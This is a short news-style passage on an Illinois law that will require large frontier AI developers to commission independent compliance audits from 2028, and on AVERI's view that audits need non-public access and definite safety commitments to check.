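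MINT Research reports that from 1 January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. AVERI, an auditing organisation led by OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, supported the law and argues that credible audits need deep, secure access to information that isn't public. Auditors will also need definite commitments to check. They can check whether a company kept a promise to add safeguards whenever a model scores above 80% on a test, but if the company promised only to consider all the evidence, they can confirm little more than that the panel met and reached a decision.
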